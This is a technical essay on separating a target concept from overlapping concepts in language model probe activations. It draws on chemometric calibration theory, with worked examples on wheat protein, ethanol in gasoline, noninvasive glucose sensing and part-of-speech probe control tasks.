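# Isolating one concept from overlapping concepts in language model activations, with lessons from chemical calibration

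## Protein in wheat: how much of the signal belongs to the target alone

A near-infrared spectrometer shines light on a sample and records how much the sample reflects at each of several wavelengths. In ground wheat, protein, moisture, starch and the coarseness of the flour all affect the readings at the same wavelengths, so no single reading tracks protein alone. Chemists therefore take samples whose protein content they already know from a slower laboratory method and fit a rule, called a calibration, that estimates protein from the whole set of readings. They call the substance they want to measure the analyte, and anything else whose effect on the readings overlaps with the analyte's signal an interferent.

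Researchers who look inside a language model for a concept such as lying do much the same arithmetic. The model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token, which is usually a word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies that vector by fitted weights to estimate whether the concept is present. The activation takes the place of the spectrum, and the interferents are other concepts. Chemists derived their results for spectra, so applying them to activations is an inference from the shared algebra.

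### The part that no interferent can imitate

In 1986 the chemist Avraham Lorber proposed a way to separate the part of a spectrum that counts as evidence of the analyte from the rest. *Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration* (Lorber, Faber and Kowalski, 1997) restated the reasoning and extended it to the kind of calibration that wheat laboratories use.

The derivation assumes that signals add. Write s for the spectrum of one unit of the analyte, and collect the interferents' spectra as the columns of a matrix S. A sample with c units of the analyte, and interferents in the amounts a, then gives the readings

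r = c·s + S·a + noise.

Some of s usually lies in the space that the columns of S span. That portion is a weighted sum of interferent spectra, so a suitable blend of interferents would produce the same readings with no analyte in the sample at all. Only the portion perpendicular to every interferent is unique to the analyte. Lorber called it the net analyte signal:

net = (I − SS⁺)s.

Here I is the identity matrix and S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S, so SS⁺ projects onto the interferents' space. Subtracting SS⁺ from I gives the projection onto everything perpendicular to the interferents' space.

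Now apply the same projection to the whole sample. The interferents vanish, because (I − SS⁺)S = 0, and apart from noise what remains is c·net. Multiply both sides by netᵀ and divide by the squared length of net. Since projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, the projection on r drops out, and

c = netᵀr / ‖net‖².

The chemist therefore needs only one vector of weights, the regression vector b = net/‖net‖², to estimate the amount of analyte from a raw spectrum. This vector corresponds to the weights of a linear probe.

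An example with three wavelengths shows the steps. Suppose one unit of the target gives the readings (3, 4, 0) and one unit of a single interferent gives (1, 0, 0). The projection removes the first wavelength, so the net signal is (0, 4, 0) and b is (0, 0.25, 0). A mixture of 2 units of target and 5 of interferent reads (11, 8, 0), and multiplying by b gives the correct amount of target, 8 × 0.25 = 2. The obvious method, which is correct when nothing overlaps, is to project the mixture onto the target's own spectrum. Here it would give (3 × 11 + 4 × 8)/25 = 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because it counts some of the interferent as target.

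A second interferent with the spectrum (0, 1, 1) overlaps with the target at the second wavelength and shrinks the net signal to (0, 2, −2). The weights become (0, 0.25, −0.25). The third wavelength now has a negative weight, even though the target does not register there, because the reading at that wavelength indicates how much of the new interferent is present. Adding 3 units of the new interferent to the earlier mixture gives readings of (11, 11, 3). The new weights still return 2, while the old ones return 2.75. If a third interferent lay outside the plane of the first two, the three together would span the three-dimensional space and leave the target no net signal.

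The chemist can detect that the old weights fail here, but cannot correct the estimate from the spectrum alone. *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration* (Olivieri, Faber and colleagues, 2006), a technical report for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), points out that a sample with an unsuspected interferent fits the model worse than the calibration samples did, and so shows up as an outlier. In the example, a model built on the first interferent alone cannot account for the 3 units at the third wavelength. To correct the estimate, the chemist needs calibration samples in which the amount of the new interferent varied.

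### Sensitivity, selectivity and the detection limit

Chemists derive three numbers from the length of the net signal. The first is sensitivity, which is that length for one unit of the analyte, ‖net‖, and equals 1/‖b‖. In the example it is 4 with one interferent and 2.83 with two. Olivieri, in *Analytical Figures of Merit* (2014), derives the same quantity by dividing the noise in the readings by the noise in the resulting estimate. When the net signal is short, the weights must be long, so they amplify noise more.

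The IUPAC report of Olivieri and colleagues gives a fuller error formula, in which the variance of a prediction is approximately

h·s_c² + h·s_r²/SEN² + s_r²/SEN².

SEN is the sensitivity, s_r is the noise in the readings, and s_c is the error in the reference values of the calibration samples. The leverage h measures how far a sample lies from the centre of the calibration samples, relative to their spread. The last term is the noise in the new sample's spectrum, which remains however good the calibration was.

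In *The prediction error in CLS and PLS*, Nadler and Coifman (2005) confirmed the simple version for classical least squares, the method that starts from known spectra. With a very large calibration set, the typical error is about the noise per wavelength divided by the length of the net signal. For n samples and p wavelengths, they also found error terms that depend on σ²p²/n², where σ is the noise level. These terms can dominate when wavelengths far outnumber samples. Activation dimensions similarly outnumber samples when a researcher probes a model with thousands of dimensions using a few hundred labelled texts, so a long net signal would not guarantee an accurate probe.

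Selectivity is the length of the net signal divided by the length of the whole signal, ‖net‖/‖s‖, and lies between 0 and 1. It equals the sine of the angle between the target's spectrum and the space spanned by the interferents' spectra. The three-wavelength target has length 5, so its selectivity is 0.8 with one interferent and 0.57 with two. The IUPAC report gives a two-wavelength example with an analyte at (2.5, 4.2) and an interferent at (2.8, 1.1). The selectivity is 0.61, so overlap removes 39 per cent of the analyte's signal.

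Low selectivity need not ruin a measurement. In *Exact presentation of multivariate calibration model as univariate calibration graph*, Faber (2000) analysed ethanol in gasoline from 391 near-infrared absorbances, using 40 samples for calibration and 40 for testing. Ethanol's selectivity was only 0.068, meaning that 93.2 per cent of its spectrum was lost to overlap, even though its broad absorption band looks nearly unique to the eye. Spectrometer noise still hardly affected the predictions, because it was only about 0.0001 absorbance units. Faber calculated that ten times as much noise would have dominated every other source of error.

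The ethanol case also suggests that comparing spectra two at a time can understate the total overlap. Ethanol's spectrum had a cosine of 0.60 with that of the base gasoline and 0.57 with that of the fuel additive MTBE. By the projection formula, those two overlaps alone would leave ethanol about 80 per cent of its signal length. Faber's fitted model, which had eight components, left under 7 per cent, presumably because ethanol's spectrum also overlapped with everything else that varied among the samples. If the directions along which a model represents concepts behave the same way, a table of modest cosines between pairs of concepts is a poor guide to how much of any one direction remains after removing its overlap with all the others together.

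The detection limit is the smallest amount that a chemist can distinguish from zero. Lorber and colleagues frame it as a test between two hypotheses, analyte absent and analyte present at the limit, with chosen rates of false alarms and misses. These rates set the threshold that the net signal has to exceed, expressed as a multiple of the noise. Dividing the threshold by the sensitivity converts it into an amount. A common rule of thumb, also given in Spectroscopy's introductory tutorial *Specificity and the Net Analyte Signal in Full-Spectrum Analysis* (2025), sets the multiple at three. With noise of 0.1 per wavelength, the target in the example has a detection limit of 0.075 units when one interferent is present and 0.106 units when two are present.

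Olivieri, Bortolato and Allegrini (2015) report in *Figures of Merit in Multiway Calibration* that chemists have no generally accepted estimator of the detection limit for partial least squares (PLS), the most common fitted regression method. PLS condenses a spectrum into a few components chosen to covary with the analyte. The detection limit is hard to define because samples with no analyte can have different background spectra, and the limit depends on the background.

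### Finding the interferents' space without their spectra

Everything so far has required knowing the matrix S. But nobody has a complete list of what varies in wheat flour, let alone the pure spectrum of each item, and nobody has such a list for a language model's activations. When S is unknown, chemists use inverse calibration, which regresses the known amounts of the analyte directly on the spectra without identifying the interferents. Until 1997, they could compute the sensitivity of such a model from the length of b, but not the net signal of an individual sample. Lorber and colleagues made that possible with a step called rank annihilation.

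Stack the calibration spectra as the rows of a matrix R, after reducing them to A significant components, and let c be the list of known analyte amounts, projected onto the same components. Take any weighted sum of the calibration spectra that contains some of the analyte, and call it q. Then subtract from every calibration spectrum a multiple of q in proportion to that sample's analyte content:

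R₋ = R − α·c·qᵀ, with α = 1/(qᵀR⁺c).

That value of α cancels the analyte's contribution exactly. The vector q also contains some interferent signal, but subtracting that signal leaves the remainder inside the interferents' space. So q need not be pure, and choosing a different q changes only α. The rank of the matrix drops from A to A − 1, and the rows of R₋ span the space that S would have spanned.

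The three-wavelength example illustrates this step. Three calibration samples contain 1, 1 and 2 units of the target and 0, 2 and 1 units of the first interferent, so their spectra are (3, 4, 0), (5, 4, 0) and (7, 8, 0). The chemist knows the target amounts but nothing about the interferent. Suppose q is the second spectrum, for which α is 1. Subtracting q from each spectrum once per unit of target leaves (−2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), which are all multiples of the interferent's spectrum, (1, 0, 0).

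Multiplying R₋ by the fitted regression vector b = R⁺c gives zero for any data. Within the A components, the "interferents' space" therefore consists of everything perpendicular to b, and the computed net signal lies along b by construction. If the regression is wrong, because of noise or because an interferent happened to rise and fall with the analyte, the net signal is wrong too. A chemist can use rank annihilation to measure how much of a spectrum a calibration uses, but the method gives no independent evidence that this part of the spectrum belongs to the analyte.

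### Fifty samples of wheat

Lorber and colleagues tried the method on data that Tom Fearn published in 1983. The data cover 50 samples of ground wheat, each with the logarithm of its reflectance at six near-infrared wavelengths and its protein content from the Kjeldahl method, which measures nitrogen chemically. They kept Fearn's division into 24 calibration samples and 26 test samples, subtracted the calibration means, and fitted a principal component regression, which first reduces the spectra to their directions of greatest variance. They used four components, and PLS gave very similar results.

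The selectivities of the test samples ranged from 0.11 to 2.13 per cent, and most were below 1 per cent. They are lower than the 80 per cent of the worked example or the 6.8 per cent of ethanol for two reasons. The pure spectrum of wheat protein was not available, so the authors divided each net signal by the length of the sample's entire spectrum, which includes starch and water. They had also subtracted the means, which leaves a sample of average protein content with almost no net signal. Even so, no sample exceeded 2.5 per cent, which by the authors' reckoning means that errors in the readings grow more than fortyfold in the estimate.

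The predictions were still useful. With one outlier excluded, the typical error was 0.29 percentage points of protein, for samples that ranged from 7.9 to 14.4 per cent. The Kjeldahl values have an error of about 0.2, so some of that 0.29 comes from the reference method. Near-infrared chemists regard protein in wheat as one of their easy applications. Hardly any of the signal belongs to protein alone, so the application is evidently easy because the instrument is steady.

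Selectivity did not predict which samples would give wrong results, so the paper compared two diagnostics for that purpose. One was leverage, which averages 4/24, or about 0.17, over the calibration samples. The other, which was new, was the correlation between a sample's net signal and the regression vector b. The six wavelengths give six dimensions, of which the model uses four, and three of those four belong to the interferents. Removing these three from a sample leaves one dimension along b and two that the model never used, which can contain only noise and unfamiliar variation. A clean sample therefore has a correlation near +1, or near −1 if its protein is below average, and contamination moves the correlation towards zero.

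| Test sample | Protein (%) | Error of estimate | Selectivity (%) | Correlation | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.66 | −0.93 | 1.14 | −0.874 | 6.85 |
| 11 | 8.66 | −0.41 | 0.84 | −0.985 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 9.27 | +0.58 | 0.11 | −0.496 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 9.43 | −0.01 | 0.49 | −0.715 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 14.44 | −0.29 | 2.13 | +1.000 | 0.92 |

Sample 1 is the outlier. The model's estimate of its protein is 0.93 points too low. The clearest sign of a problem is its leverage, which is about forty times the average. Its selectivity looks normal, and its correlation of −0.874 looks poor only when compared with that of sample 11, which has exactly the same protein content and reaches −0.985. Sample 3 has a much worse correlation than sample 1, but this is because its protein content is near the mean of 9.97 per cent, where there is little net signal and noise makes up more of what is left. Correlation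 is therefore informative only when comparing samples of similar protein content.

The correlation was useful for sample 12, which has more protein than any other test sample and required the model to extrapolate. A chemist who looked only at leverage would be wary of this sample. Its correlation of 0.9997 suggests that its spectrum is unusual only because of its protein, and the prediction error was an ordinary 0.29. Sample 10 had an error of 0.01, which is far smaller than the reference method's uncertainty, so the close match was luck. The authors advise caution with that sample because its correlation was mediocre. Leverage and correlation checks need only the calibration data and the fitted weights, and a researcher could also run them on a probe's inputs.

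### Brown's objection

The 1997 paper applies the identity b = net/‖net‖², which holds when the chemist knows every spectrum, to regressions fitted to data. Faber defended this step by arguing that the true regression vector should pick up nothing from the interferents, so it must be perpendicular to all their spectra and therefore proportional to the net signal. Faber added that such relations between true quantities need not hold for any particular estimate.

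In 2004 the chemometrician Christopher Brown rejected the argument. Brown showed that when the readings contain measurement noise, PLS and its relatives do not converge on the net signal, however many calibration samples the chemist collects. The two sides define the right answer differently. Faber's true vector is the one that ignores interferents. Regression looks for the vector with the smallest average squared error, and that vector seldom ignores an interferent completely.

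A short formula makes the objection precise. Suppose that the interferents' amounts vary independently of the target and of each other, each with variance τ², and that every wavelength carries independent noise with variance σ². The unwanted variation in the readings then has the covariance τ²SSᵀ + σ²I, and the linear weights with the smallest expected squared error point along

b ∝ (τ²SSᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹s.

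Multiplying by the inverse divides the target's signal in each direction by the unwanted variance in that direction. Directions that interferents occupy have large unwanted variance, so they receive little weight. As σ²/τ² goes to 0, their weight vanishes relative to the rest, and b approaches the net signal. As σ²/τ² grows, the interferents matter little compared with the noise, and b approaches s, the target's own spectrum. Every real calibration falls between these two limits.

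In the example with one interferent, b points along (3σ²/(τ² + σ²), 4, 0). When the noise variance is a hundredth of the interferent's variance, this is about (0.03, 4, 0), which is close to the net signal. When the two variances are equal, it is (1.5, 4, 0), which at the first wavelength is halfway between the net signal and the target's spectrum. The following comparison of errors sets both variances to 1 and scales each set of weights so that one unit of target reads as 1.

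| Weights point along | Reading per unit of interferent | Error variance from interferent | Error variance from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net signal (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Target's own spectrum (3, 4, 0) | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0400 | 0.0544 |
| Least squared error (1.5, 4, 0) | 0.073 | 0.0054 | 0.0434 | 0.0488 |

At this noise level, even the naive projection predicts the target better than the net signal does. The best weights respond slightly to the interferent, because the first wavelength also carries some target signal and using it averages out noise. These weights work well for samples like those in the calibration set, but poorly if a later batch contains far more interferent, because each unit of interferent still shifts the estimate by 0.073.

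Neal Gallagher and Nathanial Watson of the software firm Eigenvector Research compare the two policies in *Classical Least Squares and Clutter Suppression* (Spectroscopy, 2026). Their extended least squares projects out the interferents' space entirely, as Lorber did. Their generalised least squares weights the readings by the inverse of the interferents' measured covariance matrix. That matrix often can't be inverted reliably, so they add αI to it, with α close to the noise variance, which gives the formula above. They recommend combining the two methods where it makes sense, using projection for an interferent that is always present and well known, and weighting for variation that one can only sample.

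Ridge regression also adds αI, in the same place, to keep the weight vector short. Many probes are trained with a penalty of this kind. By the same algebra, a heavily penalised probe points less towards the concept's net signal and more towards the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Two such probes may therefore disagree because their penalties were set to different strengths.

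Correlated amounts tilt b further. Suppose each extra unit of target comes, on average, with g extra units of an interferent whose spectrum is p. Then s + g·p replaces s in the regression, and the regression suppresses the interferent less, because only the part that varies independently of the target still does harm. In the earlier example, with the variances of target, interferent and noise all set to 1, the weights point along (1.5, 4, 0) when there is no correlation. A correlation of 0.5 moves them to (2, 4, 0), and one of 0.9 moves them to (3.3, 4, 0), which leans more towards the interferent than the target's own spectrum does. At a correlation of 0.9, cutting the noise variance to 0.01 brings the weights back to (0.2, 4, 0). At a correlation of exactly 1, the weights are (4, 4, 0) at every noise level, so better instruments no longer help.

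### One number for all interferents, or one for each

Lorber's selectivity depends only on the spectra, so it is 0.8 in every row of the table above, even though the three sets of weights respond quite differently to the interferent. Brown and Trent Ridder later built a framework around that difference. It uses a selectivity coefficient for each pair of analyte and interferent to describe how much a given calibration responds to that interferent.

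Such coefficients have long existed for single-wavelength methods. In the IUPAC report's two-wavelength case, the second wavelength responds 3.8 times as strongly to the analyte as to the interferent (4.2 against 1.1). For a calibration with many wavelengths, the natural counterpart is the reading from one unit of the interferent, bᵀp, divided by the reading from one unit of the target, bᵀs. The values of this ratio, in the second column of the table, are 0, 0.12 and 0.073.

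Olivieri and colleagues favored Lorber's criterion in 2006 because it relates transparently to prediction uncertainty and extends consistently to instruments that produce a matrix for each sample. They also wrote that the "radically different standpoint" of the pairwise coefficients might force a critical re-examination, and their own report contains some grounds for one. They state that the net signal is the only part of the spectrum a calibration uses, and, citing Brown among others, that inverse calibration handles noisy spectra better. But by the formula above, inverse calibration handles them better precisely because it also uses some signal that the interferents share.

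For auditing a probe, the pairwise coefficient looks more useful than Lorber's number. Lorber's number requires the directions of all the interfering concepts, and nobody has the full list. An auditor can measure the coefficient for one suspected concept at a time by varying that concept, holding the target fixed, and recording how far the probe's reading moves.

Even this can be too simple, as a recent experiment with two sugars shows. In *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data*, Eskildsen, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured fructose in the presence of sucrose by Raman spectroscopy, which records the light that molecules scatter at shifted wavelengths. They crossed five levels of fructose with five of sucrose, so the two amounts were uncorrelated, and fitted a PLS model to 150 spectra. Cross-validation selected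 two components, one for each sugar, as expected in theory, but the predictions still depended on sucrose. At low fructose, the model underestimated the fructose in samples with a lot of sucrose and overestimated it in samples with little, and at high fructose the pattern reversed.

Eskildsen and colleagues attribute the bias to compressing the spectra into a few components, but that may not fully explain why the error changes sign. If signals add and the rule is linear, a unit of sucrose shifts the estimate by the same amount whatever the fructose level, so neither the noise formula nor any fixed coefficient can produce the reversal. The signals probably did not quite add, either in the solutions or after the spectra were preprocessed. To correct the error, Eskildsen and colleagues used 375 further spectra of known composition to train a Gaussian process, a flexible regression that also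 estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It predicted the PLS model's error from a sample's position on the two components. Subtracting the predicted error lowered the mean squared error, and the error estimates were also reliable on 12 mixtures outside the original grid.

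## Glucose in living tissue: a calibration that predicts well without measuring glucose

In the fructose experiment, Eskildsen and colleagues mixed the two sugars in every combination, so a calibration could not use one as a proxy for the other. A chemist measuring blood glucose through the skin cannot control the mixture this way. Glucose rises and falls over hours, and so do skin temperature, water content and probe pressure. A sensor that needs no blood would spare people with diabetes many finger pricks, so several groups tried to develop one. They collected near-infrared spectra during a session of several hours, fitted a PLS calibration to glucose values from blood samples, and reported good predictions. In 1998, chemists in Iowa and Ohio obtained equally good predictions from samples that contained no glucose.

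### How PLS builds its weights

Stack the n calibration spectra as the rows of a matrix X and the known glucose values as a vector y, and subtract the means from both. PLS then builds one component at a time:

1. The weights are w = Xᵀy/‖Xᵀy‖. Among all directions of unit length, this one gives the largest covariance with y.
2. The scores are t = Xw, one number for each sample.
3. The loadings are p = Xᵀt/(tᵀt). They record how strongly each wavelength follows the scores.
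4. Deflation replaces X with X − tpᵀ, which removes everything that the component accounts for. The next round starts again from step 1 with what is left.

After A rounds, an ordinary regression of y on the scores gives each component a coefficient q = tᵀy/(tᵀt). The final regression vector is b = W(PᵀW)⁻¹q, where the columns of W are the weights, the columns of P are the loadings, and q is now the vector of coefficients. The factor (PᵀW)⁻¹ is needed because the later weights apply to deflated spectra, while b applies to raw ones.

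If y only records whether a concept is present, Xᵀy is a multiple of the difference in means. A PLS probe with one component therefore points along the difference in means, and adding more components turns it away from that direction.

The first step of PLS explains why it picks up anything that covaries with the target. Suppose glucose has the spectrum s, skin temperature has the spectrum d, and both quantities have unit variance. With many samples, Xᵀy/n approaches s + r·d, where r is the correlation between glucose and temperature in the calibration data. If d is a hundred times as long as s, a correlation of 0.01 gives temperature as large a share of the first weights as glucose. Later components can cancel that share only to the extent that temperature also varied independently of glucose. If the sample contains no glucose, s drops out and only r·d remains.

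The chemist usually chooses the number of components by cross-validation. This means setting some samples aside, fitting models with one, two, three or more components to the rest, and recording each model's error on the samples set aside. The chemist repeats this until every sample has been set aside, then picks the number of components with the lowest overall error. A check like this is necessary because PLS uses y to choose the components, and so fits more flexibly than their number suggests. Krämer and Sugiyama (2011), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, measured this flexibility on ozone data with 12 variables. Every PLS model with at least one component used at least 4 degrees of freedom, and those with three or more used over 10. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise, but not against a drift shared by the fitted samples and the samples set aside.

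### Tissue with no glucose in it

Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998), in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra*, used a laboratory model that imitates the spectra of human tissue and deliberately left glucose out of it. They assigned an invented glucose value to each successive spectrum and fitted PLS calibrations. The calibrations could not predict values assigned at random. When the values followed a curve over time, the calibrations appeared to work, with errors essentially identical to those that other groups had published as evidence of successful measurement. Arnold and colleagues attributed this to some uncontrolled feature of the experiment that had, by chance, drifted in a way that resembled the invented glucose curve.

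Their result shows that a low prediction error on spectra collected in sequence is not evidence that the published calibrations measured glucose, since the error would have looked the same if they had not. The calibrations may still have measured glucose.

A standard approximation from time-series statistics shows why the order of the labels matters so much. Two unrelated series of n readings still have some sample correlation, with a variance of about

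(1/n) · Σ ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k),

where ρₓ(k) and ρᵧ(k) are the correlations of each series with itself k readings later, and the sum runs over all lags in both directions. Shuffling the labels reduces ρᵧ(k) to zero everywhere except at k = 0, so the variance is 1/n. For 360 readings, a typical chance correlation is then 0.05. Now let both series change smoothly, with a memory of about 50 readings, so that each autocorrelation is 0.98 to the power |k|. The sum comes to about 50, and a typical chance correlation is 0.37. PLS can add up several such drifts, so it can reproduce a good part of a glucose curve that has no connection with any of them.

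### One rat, seven hours

The Iowa group later ran the same test on a living animal. In *In vivo near-infrared spectroscopy of rat skin tissue with varying blood glucose*, Olesberg, Liu and colleagues (2006) kept a rat's blood glucose at its normal level for three hours, raised it above 30 millimoles per litre (mM) by infusing glucose into a vein, held it there for two hours and then let it fall. They recorded spectra of the rat's skin throughout. *Selectivity Assessment of Noninvasive Glucose Measurements* (2007) fitted PLS calibrations to 360 spectra covering seven hours, using three sets of labels.

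The prediction error was 1.98 mM with the correct glucose values and 13.3 mM with the same values in random order. The second error is about as large as that from ignoring the spectra and always guessing the average, which would be about 12 mM, the standard deviation of a rough reconstruction of the glucose curve (6 mM for three hours, 32 mM for two, and a steady fall over the last two). If the researchers had stopped after this comparison, the calibration would have looked sound.

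They also shifted the glucose values by two hours relative to the spectra. The error rose only to 3.2 mM, and 99 per cent of the readings fell in the clinically acceptable zones of an error grid, a chart that sorts glucose readings by how much acting on them could harm a patient. The squared error was 98 per cent lower with the correct labels than with the random labels, and 94 per cent lower with the shifted labels.

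In the rough reconstruction, the shifted curve has a correlation of only about −0.2 with the true one, assuming that values shifted past the end of the session wrap around to its start. True glucose could then explain about 4 per cent of the variance in the shifted labels. Nearly all of the apparent success with the shifted labels must therefore come from something else that changed during those seven hours, and a calibration with the correct labels could use the same changes.

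Shuffling and shifting the labels both break their link to glucose, but shuffling also destroys the smoothness that lets a drift be mistaken for glucose, while shifting preserves it. This is why the calibration looked specific to glucose when tested with shuffled labels but not with shifted ones.

A random split into training and test readings fails for a related reason. The rat's spectra are about 70 seconds apart. If a chemist sets aside a quarter of them at random, 15 out of 16 test readings have an immediate neighbour in the training set, taken when the skin and the instrument were in almost the same state. The test error then measures how well the calibration interpolates within one session. Setting aside a long continuous block is better, and using a different day or a different animal is better still. Likewise, when testing probes, neighbouring tokens of one text, or several questions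 built from one template, should fall on the same side of the split.

### How many shifts make a test

A single two-hour shift is a demonstration, and a statistical test requires many shifts and some assumptions. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a conservative version. The researcher shifts one series by every amount from −N to N steps and rejects independence at level α if the true alignment ranks among the top α(N + 1) of the 2N + 1 results. At the 5 per cent level with N = 19, the true alignment must rank above all 38 others. This test has about half the power of an approximate test, and its significance level is guaranteed only if the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time.

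Circular shifting, in which values pushed off the end return at the beginning, has similar requirements. According to *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), a paper on estimating networks from time series, such a test is valid only when the shifts do not change the distribution under the null hypothesis. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, adds that the method is difficult in practice because a small shift leaves a smooth signal nearly aligned with itself, and a short recording does not allow enough large shifts.

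The rat session meets neither condition well. It contains one infusion, so it is hardly stationary, and the glucose curve takes hours to change, so only a few shifts differ usefully from each other. The correct labels gave a smaller error than the shifted ones (1.98 against 3.2 mM), but with only one shift to compare, this is weak evidence that the spectra contain glucose information.

### Comparing the weights with pure glucose

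Better evidence has to come from outside the labels. The Iowa group obtained it from the first three hours of the session, when glucose was constant and any change in the spectra had to have another cause. Olesberg and colleagues computed the principal components of those baseline spectra and used them to define the interferents' space, the matrix S of the wheat example. They then compared the part of the high-glucose spectra perpendicular to all of these components with the net analyte signal of glucose, and found significant similarities. Subtracting the early spectra from the late ones would have shown little, because changes in factors such as skin-fold thickness affect absorbance much more than glucose does.

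The 2007 analysis applied the idea to the calibrations themselves by computing a net analyte signal from the spectrum of pure glucose and the baseline spectra, then comparing the PLS regression vectors with it. The vector from the correct labels resembled the net signal, but the vector from wrong labels did not, however well it predicted them. Brown's objection implies that even a sound calibration was unlikely to match the signal exactly. Agreement is still informative because this net signal, unlike the one from rank annihilation, does not depend on the glucose labels.

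The check would miss a disturbance that began with the infusion, because the three hours of baseline capture only disturbances that occurred in that time. The study used one animal in one session, so no calibration had to predict glucose on another day. The researchers also had a stake in a company developing glucose sensors. This conflict of interest matters more for their reassuring finding that the skin spectra contain glucose information than for the result with shifted labels, which makes this kind of sensor harder to validate.

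A chemist can also use the pure spectrum to build the weights. In *Noninvasive Monitoring of Glucose Using Near-Infrared Reflection Spectroscopy of Skin*, Heise and colleagues (2021) used a "spectral Wiener filter", which combines the known glucose spectrum with the measured covariance of everything else, much like the inverse-covariance weights in the wheat example. The weights are built without glucose labels, so a chance correlation with the labels cannot affect them. The method was tested on two days of glucose tolerance tests, in which a person drinks a glucose solution and their glucose level rises and falls over a few hours. Its accuracy was far below what a usable device needs, perhaps partly because glucose levels in the skin lag behind those in the blood.

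Another group used Raman spectroscopy to repeat the exercise with invented glucose profiles in tissue models with constant glucose, in an animal and in a human volunteer. Calibrations fitted to the true profiles could make predictions from spectra collected afterwards, most clearly in the tissue models, but those fitted to the invented profiles could not. Raman spectra also produced fewer chance correlations than near-infrared spectra, presumably because glucose has sharper features in Raman spectra. The group attributed most of the chance correlations in living subjects to uncontrolled physiological changes.

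Raman measurements also drift, because tissue fluoresces under the laser and the fluorescence fades during the session. In a person with diabetes, glucose may rise throughout a tolerance test, so it becomes strongly anticorrelated with fluorescence. In simulations with realistic noise, calibrations trained on such data had an error of 16.3 mM on new samples, compared with 5.3 mM when glucose and fluorescence were almost uncorrelated. Shifting the labels would not necessarily expose this problem. If fluorescence fell whenever glucose rose, a shift would misalign the labels with both, and the drop in accuracy would look like evidence that the calibration measures glucose. The shift control measures how well a calibration can predict an arbitrary smooth curve, so it can detect chance correlations with drift. It is poor at detecting a confounder, which is something else that reliably changes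 with the target and that a calibration can learn in its place.

By March 2025 the field had moved towards testing across people. *Calibration and performance of a Raman-based device for non-invasive glucose monitoring* describes a device that uses a model pre-trained on past clinical data, plus ten calibration readings from each patient. In 50 people with type 2 diabetes, its readings differed from the reference by 12.8 per cent on average, and all of them fell in the two best zones of the error grid. The grid result alone would be weak evidence, since the rat's shifted labels nearly passed that test too. The pre-trained model is more persuasive, because drift specific to one session cannot have shaped it.

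### Control tasks for language model probes

Probing language models for grammar raises a version of this problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe can reach high accuracy by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, without using any other grammatical information in the activations. To measure how well a probe could do by memorising, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe again on these labels. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

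Unlike Lorber's selectivity, this one is a difference in percentage points, depends on the type of probe and how it was trained, and can be negative. A calibration can have low selectivity in one sense and high selectivity in the other. Ethanol in gasoline had very low selectivity in Lorber's sense, but its calibration predicted well and would presumably have failed on shuffled values, which would give it high selectivity in the other sense.

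These are the results for a linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The untrained network contextualised ELMo's word embeddings with random weights. Figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Activations from | Linear: real tags | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Network: real tags | Network: control | Network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
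| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1 the two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the network can also learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy, which was 97.2 per cent. In the comparison between layers, probes are slightly more accurate on layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this advantage may come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

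The random tags resemble the shifted glucose values more than the shuffled ones. They carry no grammatical information, but a word tends to keep its tag, and a probe could exploit that. If Hewitt and Liang had shuffled tags across individual word occurrences, no probe could have predicted them on new text, and every probe would have looked selective. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also mapped each distinct word to one random tag.

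The design has drawn two objections. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that it yields an unnatural and fairly trivial task. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it is always one or the other, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. The second objection is that subtracting control accuracy removes more than the probe's own capacity. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as something only the probe itself can learn, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model. The table above also suggests that control accuracy depends on the activations, since one linear probe scores 75.7, 71.2 and 65.2 per cent on the control task depending on where they came from. Control accuracy therefore mixes the probe's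 capacity with how easily the activations reveal word identity. This is tolerable for detecting memorisation, which needs both, but misleading as a measure of the probe alone.

### What shuffled labels leave open

Later descriptions of control tasks often mention the random labels but omit the structure. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The rat calibration meets that standard very well, even though it does not measure glucose.

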